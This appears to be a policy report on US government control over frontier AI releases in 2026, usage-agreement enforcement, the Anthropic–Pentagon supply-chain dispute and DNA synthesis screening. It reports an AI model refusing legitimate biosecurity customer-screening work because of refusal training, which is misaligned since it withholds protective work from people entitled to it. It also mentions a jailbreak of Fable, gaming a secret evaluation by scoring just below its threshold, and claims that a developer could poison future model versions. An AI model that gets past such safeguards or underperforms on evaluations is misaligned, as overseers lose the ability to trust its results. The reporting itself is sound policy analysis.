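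The letter gave no details of the danger. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

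That is a good argument about consistency, because every developer's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind. It is less conclusive about the danger, since a more skilled attacker might have taken the same technique further. Outsiders cannot judge because the government has not published its evidence.

The directive also took Mythos 5 away from defenders that Anthropic had already vetted, because of a reported weakness in Fable, the public model. A jailbreak of Fable might give a stranger some of the abilities of Mythos 5, but Mythos customers already have those abilities.

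Access began to return on June 26, when Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Announcing this, he referred to a government evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). On June 30, Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Willison, 2026). Fable then returned to the public, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organizations, starting with the US ones that Commerce had accepted.

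### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group instead. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

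The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. But Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also described the companies as government-approved.

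OpenAI complied but objected. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, it argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. The preview lasted 13 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad release on July 9.

### How export law can reach a model on a server

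Congress wrote export-control law for things that cross a border, such as machine parts, software and technical drawings, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which of them need a license. A model like Mythos stays on its developer's servers, and users never get the weights. Commerce therefore had to stretch the law in several places to require a license for access to such a model, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

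Commerce first had to treat the model as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, which Lutnick's letter did not identify. An earlier rule covered model weights, but the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it. Mayer Brown knows of no previous case in which Commerce controlled a model as such.

Commerce also had to treat remote access as an export. BIS had said the opposite in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concluded that someone who uses software over the internet, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, has not received an export. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS did not have it.

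Finally, Commerce needed legal authority to impose the license requirement, and Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Commerce fairly regularly sends chip exporters such "is-informed" letters about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

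Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis. That fear does not explain why the ban also covered people such as Canadian accountants. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls within three weeks, so the courts may never have to decide whether they were lawful, and another administration could impose similar ones.

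### Nationality as a test of trust

Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. This is how an export rule could stop a foreign Anthropic engineer in California from using a model built by colleagues in the same office.

Developers do not normally sort their users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A developer could check an individual applicant's nationality from a passport. This would be much harder when the customer is a business that has thousands of employees or builds the model into a product for the public, and the developer would have to rely on the business to check.

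Nationality is also poor evidence of what someone will do. The directive would have blocked a security team at a foreign hospital but not an American criminal. Lutnick partly conceded this on June 26 by including the trusted partners' foreign employees in his exemption. From then on, access to Mythos 5 depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, much as it does in the developers' own tiers.

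### The argument that this is licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and makes the case at length in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but that together the steps let the administration set the standards for a model, choose its first users, and decide when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to its limits two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its newest products. By July 8, the press was reporting that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, a phrase that suggests a permit.

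The government maintains that the arrangement is voluntary. The order disclaims licensing, and the law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post denying that the White House oversees AI models at all, because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". OpenAI also presented its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). At the end of September, six developers signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this as a sign that the country would stick to self-regulation.

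Conner's argument is the more convincing one for June. Anthropic was under a literal license requirement for 18 days, and OpenAI had good reason to think it might be next if it refused. The period since then is harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer joined the framework freely or out of fear. In its analysis of the order itself, Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without authority from a statute, and that the order invokes none. If so, a developer that refused and went to court might well win, but it could lose months of sales while it waited.

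Conner accepts some restrictions. The Center for American Progress agrees that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to write the rules and courts to review their use. Anthropic also said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

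### What the public has not been told

The administration finished its framework at the end of July but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on August 7 and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which customers get access to the technology.

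The government answered on October 30. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications. Protect Democracy had also asked for documents that identify the trusted partners, the legal authority for the framework, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

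One argument for keeping the NSA's test secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That argument does not justify secrecy about the legal basis or how an organization becomes a trusted partner. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, publish what they ask of applicants. A company that the government excludes cannot find out why, and the order expressly creates no right enforceable in court.

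Members of Congress have also had to ask about the legal authority for the directive and the criteria for lifting it, in a letter that two Democrats and two Republicans sent to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Representative Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). On August 4, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its opaque standards. Conner lists open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

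Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, including Chinese ones, so it can delay an American model that its developer still controls, but not an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. If open-weight models trail frontier models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, a full 30-day review would use up a seventh to a quarter of defenders' head start, except for defenders the government admits early.

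### The government's say over Project Glasswing

The evidence that the White House tried to limit the number of Glasswing partners is thin. It comes from Claw Times, a minor outlet, which relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials opposed wider access to Mythos in the spring. They reportedly worried about security and feared that more customers would strain the government's own use of the model. Anthropic nevertheless expanded the project on June 2, the day Trump signed the order.

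The government's role in choosing users is much clearer for the last days of June, when only organizations that Commerce had exempted could use Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as US organizations, which suggests that Glasswing partners abroad had to wait longer. Since Lutnick withdrew the controls, no public rule has required Anthropic to get government approval for a new partner, although Anthropic and the government jointly review applications for the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program. Officials may also influence Anthropic's choice of partners through the framework, under which they help select trusted partners.

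### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three ways to put the government's role into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, whereas the June order gave the central decision to the NSA. The proposals differ in who tests a model and whether its developer must wait for permission.

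| Bill | Who tests the model | Who controls its release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The developer, unless the government blocks a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, which must approve each advanced model first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |

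The MONITOR Act is the closest to what happened to GPT-5.6, and Hashim and colleagues see it as formalizing the administration's current approach. The developer would need approval before selling a model. Under the other two, the government would have to act to stop a release, so a slow or understaffed regulator would hold up fewer models but might miss a dangerous one.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control over a developer's internal use of its models. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the government could keep a model even from the developer's own staff. Once a model was cleared, its developer would probably still decide who got into a trusted-access tier, because none of the three is mainly about choosing customers.

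The SAFE AI Act is also the only one with a Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

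## What usage agreements can and cannot enforce

The limits on an approved customer currently come mostly from its contract with the developer. OpenAI publishes the terms for Daybreak, its tiered program for cyber defenders, so anyone can examine which ones the company could enforce.

A Daybreak customer may work only on systems, accounts, networks or data that it owns or has explicit permission to test. It may use the models only internally, and may not resell access, relay outsiders' requests to the model (proxying), or connect the model to products that its own customers use. It must also accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids using OpenAI's services to compromise an information system. The ban covers dual-use work if the person doing it has malicious intent or lacks authorization.

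OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber* contains the fuller contract. It is a Romanian application page with the legal terms in English, and it still used the program's original name in August 2026. The customer guarantees that its answers on the form are true and promises to report any changes. A false answer is a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract. The customer is also responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that an outsider is using them.

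### What OpenAI can block, detect or only trust

OpenAI enforces some of these terms in software. Daybreak is off by default and GPT-6 Cyber is normally tied to listed internet addresses, so customers are unlikely to break the ban on product traffic by accident. They could still deliberately pass outsiders' requests through an approved internal project, because those requests would carry a valid key and come from a listed address.

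Resale and proxying leave traces that OpenAI may detect. A security team usually works on its own employer's systems, while a reseller's traffic would cover many unrelated targets and might run day and night. Anthropic found networks of fraudulent accounts through similar patterns. OpenAI's general services agreement lets the company use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but it has less content to review when a customer has zero data retention.

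The Cyber Abuse Policy depends on the customer's authorization and intent, the two facts a request is least likely to reveal. OpenAI must largely trust customers to stay within authorized systems. A request may include the target's address, but OpenAI never sees the letter between two companies that gives permission to test it. OpenAI could ask customers to prove that they control a website by placing a code on it, as the companies that issue website certificates do, but this wouldn't help with an internal network or a suspicious program that arrived by email. Intent is even harder to verify than authorization.

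### Four remedies and four kinds of user

If OpenAI discovers a breach, its quickest remedy is suspension. The contract lets it suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund and without going to court. It can also demand more documents before the customer continues. But suspension only stops future use, so the customer keeps any exploit the model has already written.

Damages, the money a court awards for a loss, fit this kind of misuse badly because when a customer hacks a stranger, the stranger suffers most of the loss and OpenAI suffers little. The contract partly addresses this with an indemnity, which requires a customer who breaks the terms to reimburse OpenAI if a third party makes it pay for the harm. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply, but the victim gets nothing directly from this clause.

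OpenAI can close an account faster than it can get an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. But a court can also order former customers to stop using or selling material they already have. To get an injunction, OpenAI would need to know whom to sue. US courts generally consider whether the harm is irreparable, whether money would be inadequate, how the order would affect each side, and whether it would serve the public.

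Criminal law is the last resort, and prosecutors decide whether to use it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database. The law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain.

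An approved Daybreak user who asks for a forbidden exploit is in much the same position as the sergeant. Breaking the usage agreement is probably not a crime against OpenAI under this law. A user who then breaks into somebody's network commits a crime against the network's owner, with or without a usage agreement. Someone who logs in to Daybreak with a stolen password also commits a crime, because OpenAI never gave that person access.

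*Van Buren* left open whether a contract can make part of a computer off-limits, or whether only a technical barrier can. This gives developers a legal reason to build their terms into software where they can, because a customer who gets around a block in OpenAI's software is easier to prosecute than one who only breaks a contract term.

The table applies the four remedies to users who fit the contract's assumptions less and less well. Since OpenAI identifies the people it approves, an anonymous user would be someone using stolen credentials or a false identity.

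| User | Suspension | Damages | Injunction | Criminal law on computer access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Works, but costs the developer a customer | Most useful here, since the company has assets and signed the indemnity | Likely to be obeyed | Covers attacks on others, probably not a breach of terms alone |
| Foreign user | Works as well as at home | Hard to collect if the assets are abroad | A foreign court may not enforce it | Can apply, but needs an arrest or extradition |
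| Anonymous user | Works until the person finds another account | None until someone identifies the user | Little use against the user until then | Clear offense if the login was stolen, but police must find the thief |
| Client who signed nothing | Possible only by suspending the approved customer | No contract claim against the client, only against the customer | Needs other grounds, such as deliberately inducing the breach | Uncertain if the customer lent its login |

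The client is the most difficult case because the customer may have given it access. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled on a similar arrangement, in which a company called Power Ventures accessed Facebook with the permission of Facebook's users. The court held that Power Ventures broke the hacking law by continuing after Facebook told it in writing to stop. OpenAI could send a client a similar letter, which would strengthen OpenAI's position if the client continued. But the letter would not help against a client that has only received a finished exploit, because that client has never accessed OpenAI's computers.

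Suspension is the only remedy that works reasonably well against both foreign users and large companies, and the developer can apply it within minutes. The other three remedies depend on finding a person or assets that a court can reach. Identity verification is useful partly because it can identify a user whom a court could order to pay.

### The argument that AI terms are a mirage

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that the terms attached to AI models are legally much weaker than they look. Users often break them. When the article appeared, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce the terms.

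Copyright would be a powerful way to enforce usage terms because it binds even people who never signed an agreement. But US copyright protects only works with a human author. A training algorithm sets a model's weights, and the model generates its own answers, so copyright probably protects neither. If so, the developer has no copyright to license, and a user who breaks the license terms does not infringe copyright.

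That leaves contract law, which in the United States is mostly state law. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to controlling copying, and recent court decisions have made this a greater obstacle. A developer that uses a contract to stop people from copying uncopyrightable answers may therefore lose in court. Henderson and Lemley consider the hacking law and the ban on breaking digital locks to be limited substitutes. They expect terms against building a competing model to be even harder to enforce than terms against harmful use, which would make it harder for a developer to win a lawsuit over distillation.

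Henderson and Lemley also think that many of these terms should fail, because they discourage honest research, restrict competition and create something like copyright where none should exist. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are bad and ban them, though they accept that this would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) discuss going further by voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

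Trusted-access agreements can withstand much of this criticism. A developer's terms are hardest to enforce when the model is open-weight or when strangers accept the terms with a click. A Daybreak customer, by contrast, is an identified business that has signed a contract for a service on OpenAI's computers. Its promise not to attack other people's networks has little to do with copying, so copyright law is unlikely to override it. OpenAI also doesn't need a copyright to close an account.

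Legislation is also slower than a usage agreement and intervenes later. Hacking is already illegal, but the police can usually do little until somebody has attacked or is preparing to. OpenAI can act earlier, by suspending a customer for a false answer on an application form. Henderson and Lemley's argument still applies fully to a client who signed nothing and to anyone who gets an exploit secondhand, because a contract does not bind them, though copyright might have covered them.

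### Signed agreements for genetic data, then a ban by country

Since 2007, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used signed agreements to control access to sensitive data in its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which holds genetic and medical data from study volunteers. A researcher who wants the restricted data submits a request describing the planned work, which an official of the researcher's institution also signs. An NIH committee checks whether the work fits what the volunteers agreed to. Approval normally lasts a year, and the researcher must report on the work to renew it.

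The researcher promises not to try to identify the volunteers, not to share the data with anyone outside the approved request, and to report security incidents promptly. Once the data is on a university's computers, the NIH cannot directly stop its use and has no record of each use. It can refuse further access and ask the institution to act. The NIH therefore has to trust its users more than OpenAI does.

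According to its published figures, the NIH approved more than 2,200 investigators in roughly the first six years and recorded at most a few dozen violations. Known violations include using data for an unapproved question, sharing it with unapproved colleagues, and publishing too soon. In 2009, Yale researchers retracted a paper because they had published it during a period reserved for the scientists who collected the data.

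The low count is encouraging, but it covers only violations that somebody noticed or reported. Scientists want to publish, and a published paper shows which data they used and for what. Someone who secretly identified a volunteer would leave no such evidence, nor would a Daybreak customer who attacked a competitor. The NIH also funds many of the institutions that sign its agreements, so they have more to lose than access to one database. OpenAI has much less influence over a bank or a security firm.

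In April 2025, the NIH stopped relying on signed agreements for some foreign users and barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its restricted data. An agreement with a university in one of these countries offers little protection if its government can demand the data and no US court can intervene. The ban also excludes honest scientists there, even if they would sign an agreement.

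### A government as the customer

Governments are the hardest customers to hold to a usage agreement. OpenAI's contract exempts a government body from the uncapped indemnity if the law prohibits that body from accepting it. US federal agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises to pay. OpenAI's government terms allow only defensive work for an approved mission and forbid offensive operations and sabotage. If an agency broke these terms, OpenAI could cut off its access but would have trouble getting a court to stop the agency, because US law mostly limits contract claims against the government to money.

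Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested such limits in 2026. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. It had also granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

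The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one, permitting foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the department used the model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the system could not block anything.

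In fall 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the department demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

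Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

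The department's main argument was that Anthropic should not control how the military used Claude. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a prohibition. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

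The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department in court, argued more broadly in a statement that a company could decline the government's business but could not join military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument about who should decide how a country fights, but it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to call Anthropic a saboteur.

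### Two designations, two rulings

The department excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the courts have reached different results. The older law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version.

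Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The day after the designation became final, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Federal agencies were meanwhile working with Anthropic on Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use. Lin set the designation aside and barred agencies from carrying out the wider ban, but the government could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

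The second law, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use. On September 25, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. The majority read the law to cover the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, may manipulate a product to keep it from working. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department will need new versions.

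The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it publicly supported regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers subversion and deceit, not restrictions stated openly in a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

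The majority's reading creates a problem for any developer that wants its limits to hold. A government can secretly ignore a limit that exists only in a usage agreement. Training the model to refuse would make the limit much stronger, but under this ruling, the ability to do so helped justify Anthropic's exclusion. Developers that sell to the military now have a reason to rely only on written limits, or to set none.

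Anthropic's refusal also may not have prevented the uses it objected to. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, though Amodei dismissed its reported safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. If another supplier will accept a prohibited use, the customer can switch, so the prohibition does more to keep the supplier that imposed it from taking part than to protect the public.

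The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

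## Customer screening by makers of synthetic DNA

Most remedies in a usage agreement help only after a customer has broken it. Companies that make synthetic DNA can act earlier, because they decide whether to fill each order. They began screening orders in the late 2000s, so they have vetted customers for a hazardous product far longer than any AI developer has.

A researcher sends a genetic sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and ships it. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Scientists use such DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostics and gene therapies. But some viruses have genomes so short that a skilled laboratory can rebuild them from ordered pieces, as microbiologists did with poliovirus in 2002. That project cost $300,000, and the DNA for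 it would cost less than $1,000 today.

The company makes two checks. Sequence screening compares the order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins. Screeners call a match a "sequence of concern". Customer screening establishes who is ordering and, if there is a match, whether that person has a legitimate use for the sequence. Few other laboratory supplies allow the first check, because a company can learn much more about a buyer's plans from an order for part of the smallpox genome than from an order for a pipette.

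### An ordinary order and a flagged one

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes forms and guidance that IBBIS, a nonprofit in Geneva, has written for DNA providers. Suppose a university laboratory orders the gene for a fluorescent protein from a company it has not used before. The company asks for a name, email address, phone number, shipping address, affiliation and website, which is little more than any online shop would want. It compares the name with government watchlists, confirms that the email address works and belongs to the university, and looks up the shipping address on a map. Software finds nothing alarming in the sequence, and the company makes the DNA.

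Even these light checks can go wrong. Different people share names, especially when the names are transliterated from another script, so a watchlist match may be to the wrong person. Providers also told Carter and colleagues that scientists at respected universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa commonly use private email accounts, so an address that doesn't match the university is weak evidence against a customer.

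Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous virus, and the software flags it. The company first confirms the customer's identity more thoroughly, using a video call, a commercial identity service or a government ID. It then looks for publications, a staff page, a grant, a license to handle the pathogen, or other evidence that the customer is a working scientist in a relevant field. The documents should be recent, agree with one another, and fit the sequence ordered.

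The company also asks what the DNA is for. Customers often write only "research purposes", and a fuller answer may not help a reviewer who doesn't know the organism. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to judge flagged sequences from several species and gained new respect for professional reviewers. The form therefore asks for the signature of a biosafety officer or someone in a similar role. If that person has approved the work, the company need not assess the planned use.

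Some reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. For these, the company looks for at least two other signs, for instance that the institution is an established legal entity and that it trains its staff in biosafety. The company must also handle any export license. Finally, someone at the company decides whether to ship the order, refuse it, or ask for more documents.

### What screening costs

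Checking the customer costs more than checking the sequence. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates for gene-length orders. Averaged over all orders, sequence screening costs £0.10 per order and customer screening £0.95. For a flagged order, sequence screening costs £0.53 and customer screening £73, which can be about as much as the DNA itself.

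Acelas and colleagues do not give the share of orders that providers flag, but the cost estimates suggest an upper limit. If the two estimates describe the same practice, and flagged orders accounted for the whole average of £0.95, providers would be flagging 0.95/73 of their orders, or about 1.3%. The true share would be lower, because the light checks on everyone else also cost money. This calculation is rough, but it explains how the industry can afford thorough checks, since almost no customers have to go through them.

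AI could make customer checks cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models and two human experts the same 41 customer profiles, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The screeners had to confirm affiliations, check sanctions lists and find related publications. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised or withheld a flag correctly 90.2% of the time, against 89.0% for the experts. Screening with it cost $1.18 per customer, including human review, compared with $14.04 for human screening. The experiment did not assess the decision to ship, and the costs leave out further correspondence with the customer, which may be why even the human figure is far below £73. Acelas and colleagues also had to exclude several OpenAI and Anthropic models because their refusal training frequently led them to refuse the work on biosecurity grounds, even though the screening is meant to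 prevent biological attacks.

### How well it works

An undercover test published in 2025 found that many providers filled orders they should have questioned. IFP reports that the test's method was "hotly debated", but adds that several unpublished studies, prepared with industry and government, support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. IFP's writers worked on one of these studies and reviewed two others. Outsiders cannot check the studies, and Sentinel Bio has a stake in the finding because it funds work on screening. Still, the behavior of the large DNA companies suggests that they consider the voluntary system insufficient.

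More broadly, DNA makers have responded to criticism by asking for binding rules that would also cover their competitors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, note that companies such as Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed bills to require screening. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials made the same demand in a June 2026 letter, which Sam Altman of OpenAI supported (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). AI developers have their own reason to want mandatory screening, because it could still stop someone who has already obtained dangerous advice from a model.

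Some companies do not screen because they think the risk is small, and there is no known case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. They also have little incentive to screen, because preventing an epidemic benefits everyone, while the company that screens spends money and time and may lose a customer. As DNA gets cheaper, the cost of screening takes a larger share of each sale, and competitors that skip it can charge less.

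### Who has to screen

The industry wrote the first common rules. Five large providers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a protocol for screening sequences and customers, keeping records, and refusing and reporting orders. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) counts 23 members and notes that a company must demonstrate its screening to join but never has to pass another test. SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* summarizes an earlier version of the protocol, which allowed members to supply regulated sequences only to verified laboratories and not to resellers. This rule addressed what AI developers now call downstream access.

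NTI's staff profile *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* puts the consortium members' share of the world market at 80%. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. These findings can both be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA. The number of companies that screen matters more for security than their market share, because someone with bad intentions can choose a supplier that doesn't screen.

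The US government issued screening guidance in 2010 and replaced it in 2023. HHS's *SynNA Guidance 2023* is voluntary. It recommends baseline standards and urges providers to screen for any sequence known to make something infectious or toxic, not just sequences from regulated organisms. The first federal requirement came with the 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. As a condition of funding, scientists with federal life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA only from providers that declared they followed the framework's rules. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, providers were to screen sequences of 200 letters or more from April 2025, and of 50 or more from October 2026.

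President Trump intervened days after the first of those dates. His executive order of May 5, 2025, gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what changes:

- Suppliers must send every order of 50 letters or more through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
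- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. Under the old framework, suppliers vouched for themselves.
- New benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A grant recipient who buys elsewhere can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

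The policy still applies only to people who take federal money. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of a story in *Science*, quotes three specialists who welcome the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that someone could divide an order among suppliers so that none sees anything worth flagging. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers are allowed but not required to replace or buy back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

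| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | In use, latest version from 2024 | Member companies, by their own commitment |
| US guidance of 2023 | Voluntary, the new policy will supersede parts of it | Nobody |
| US framework of 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 | Formerly, recipients of federal life-science funding |
| US national policy of 2026 | Taking effect in phases until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
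| Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | Pending | Nobody yet |
| UK guidance of 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody |
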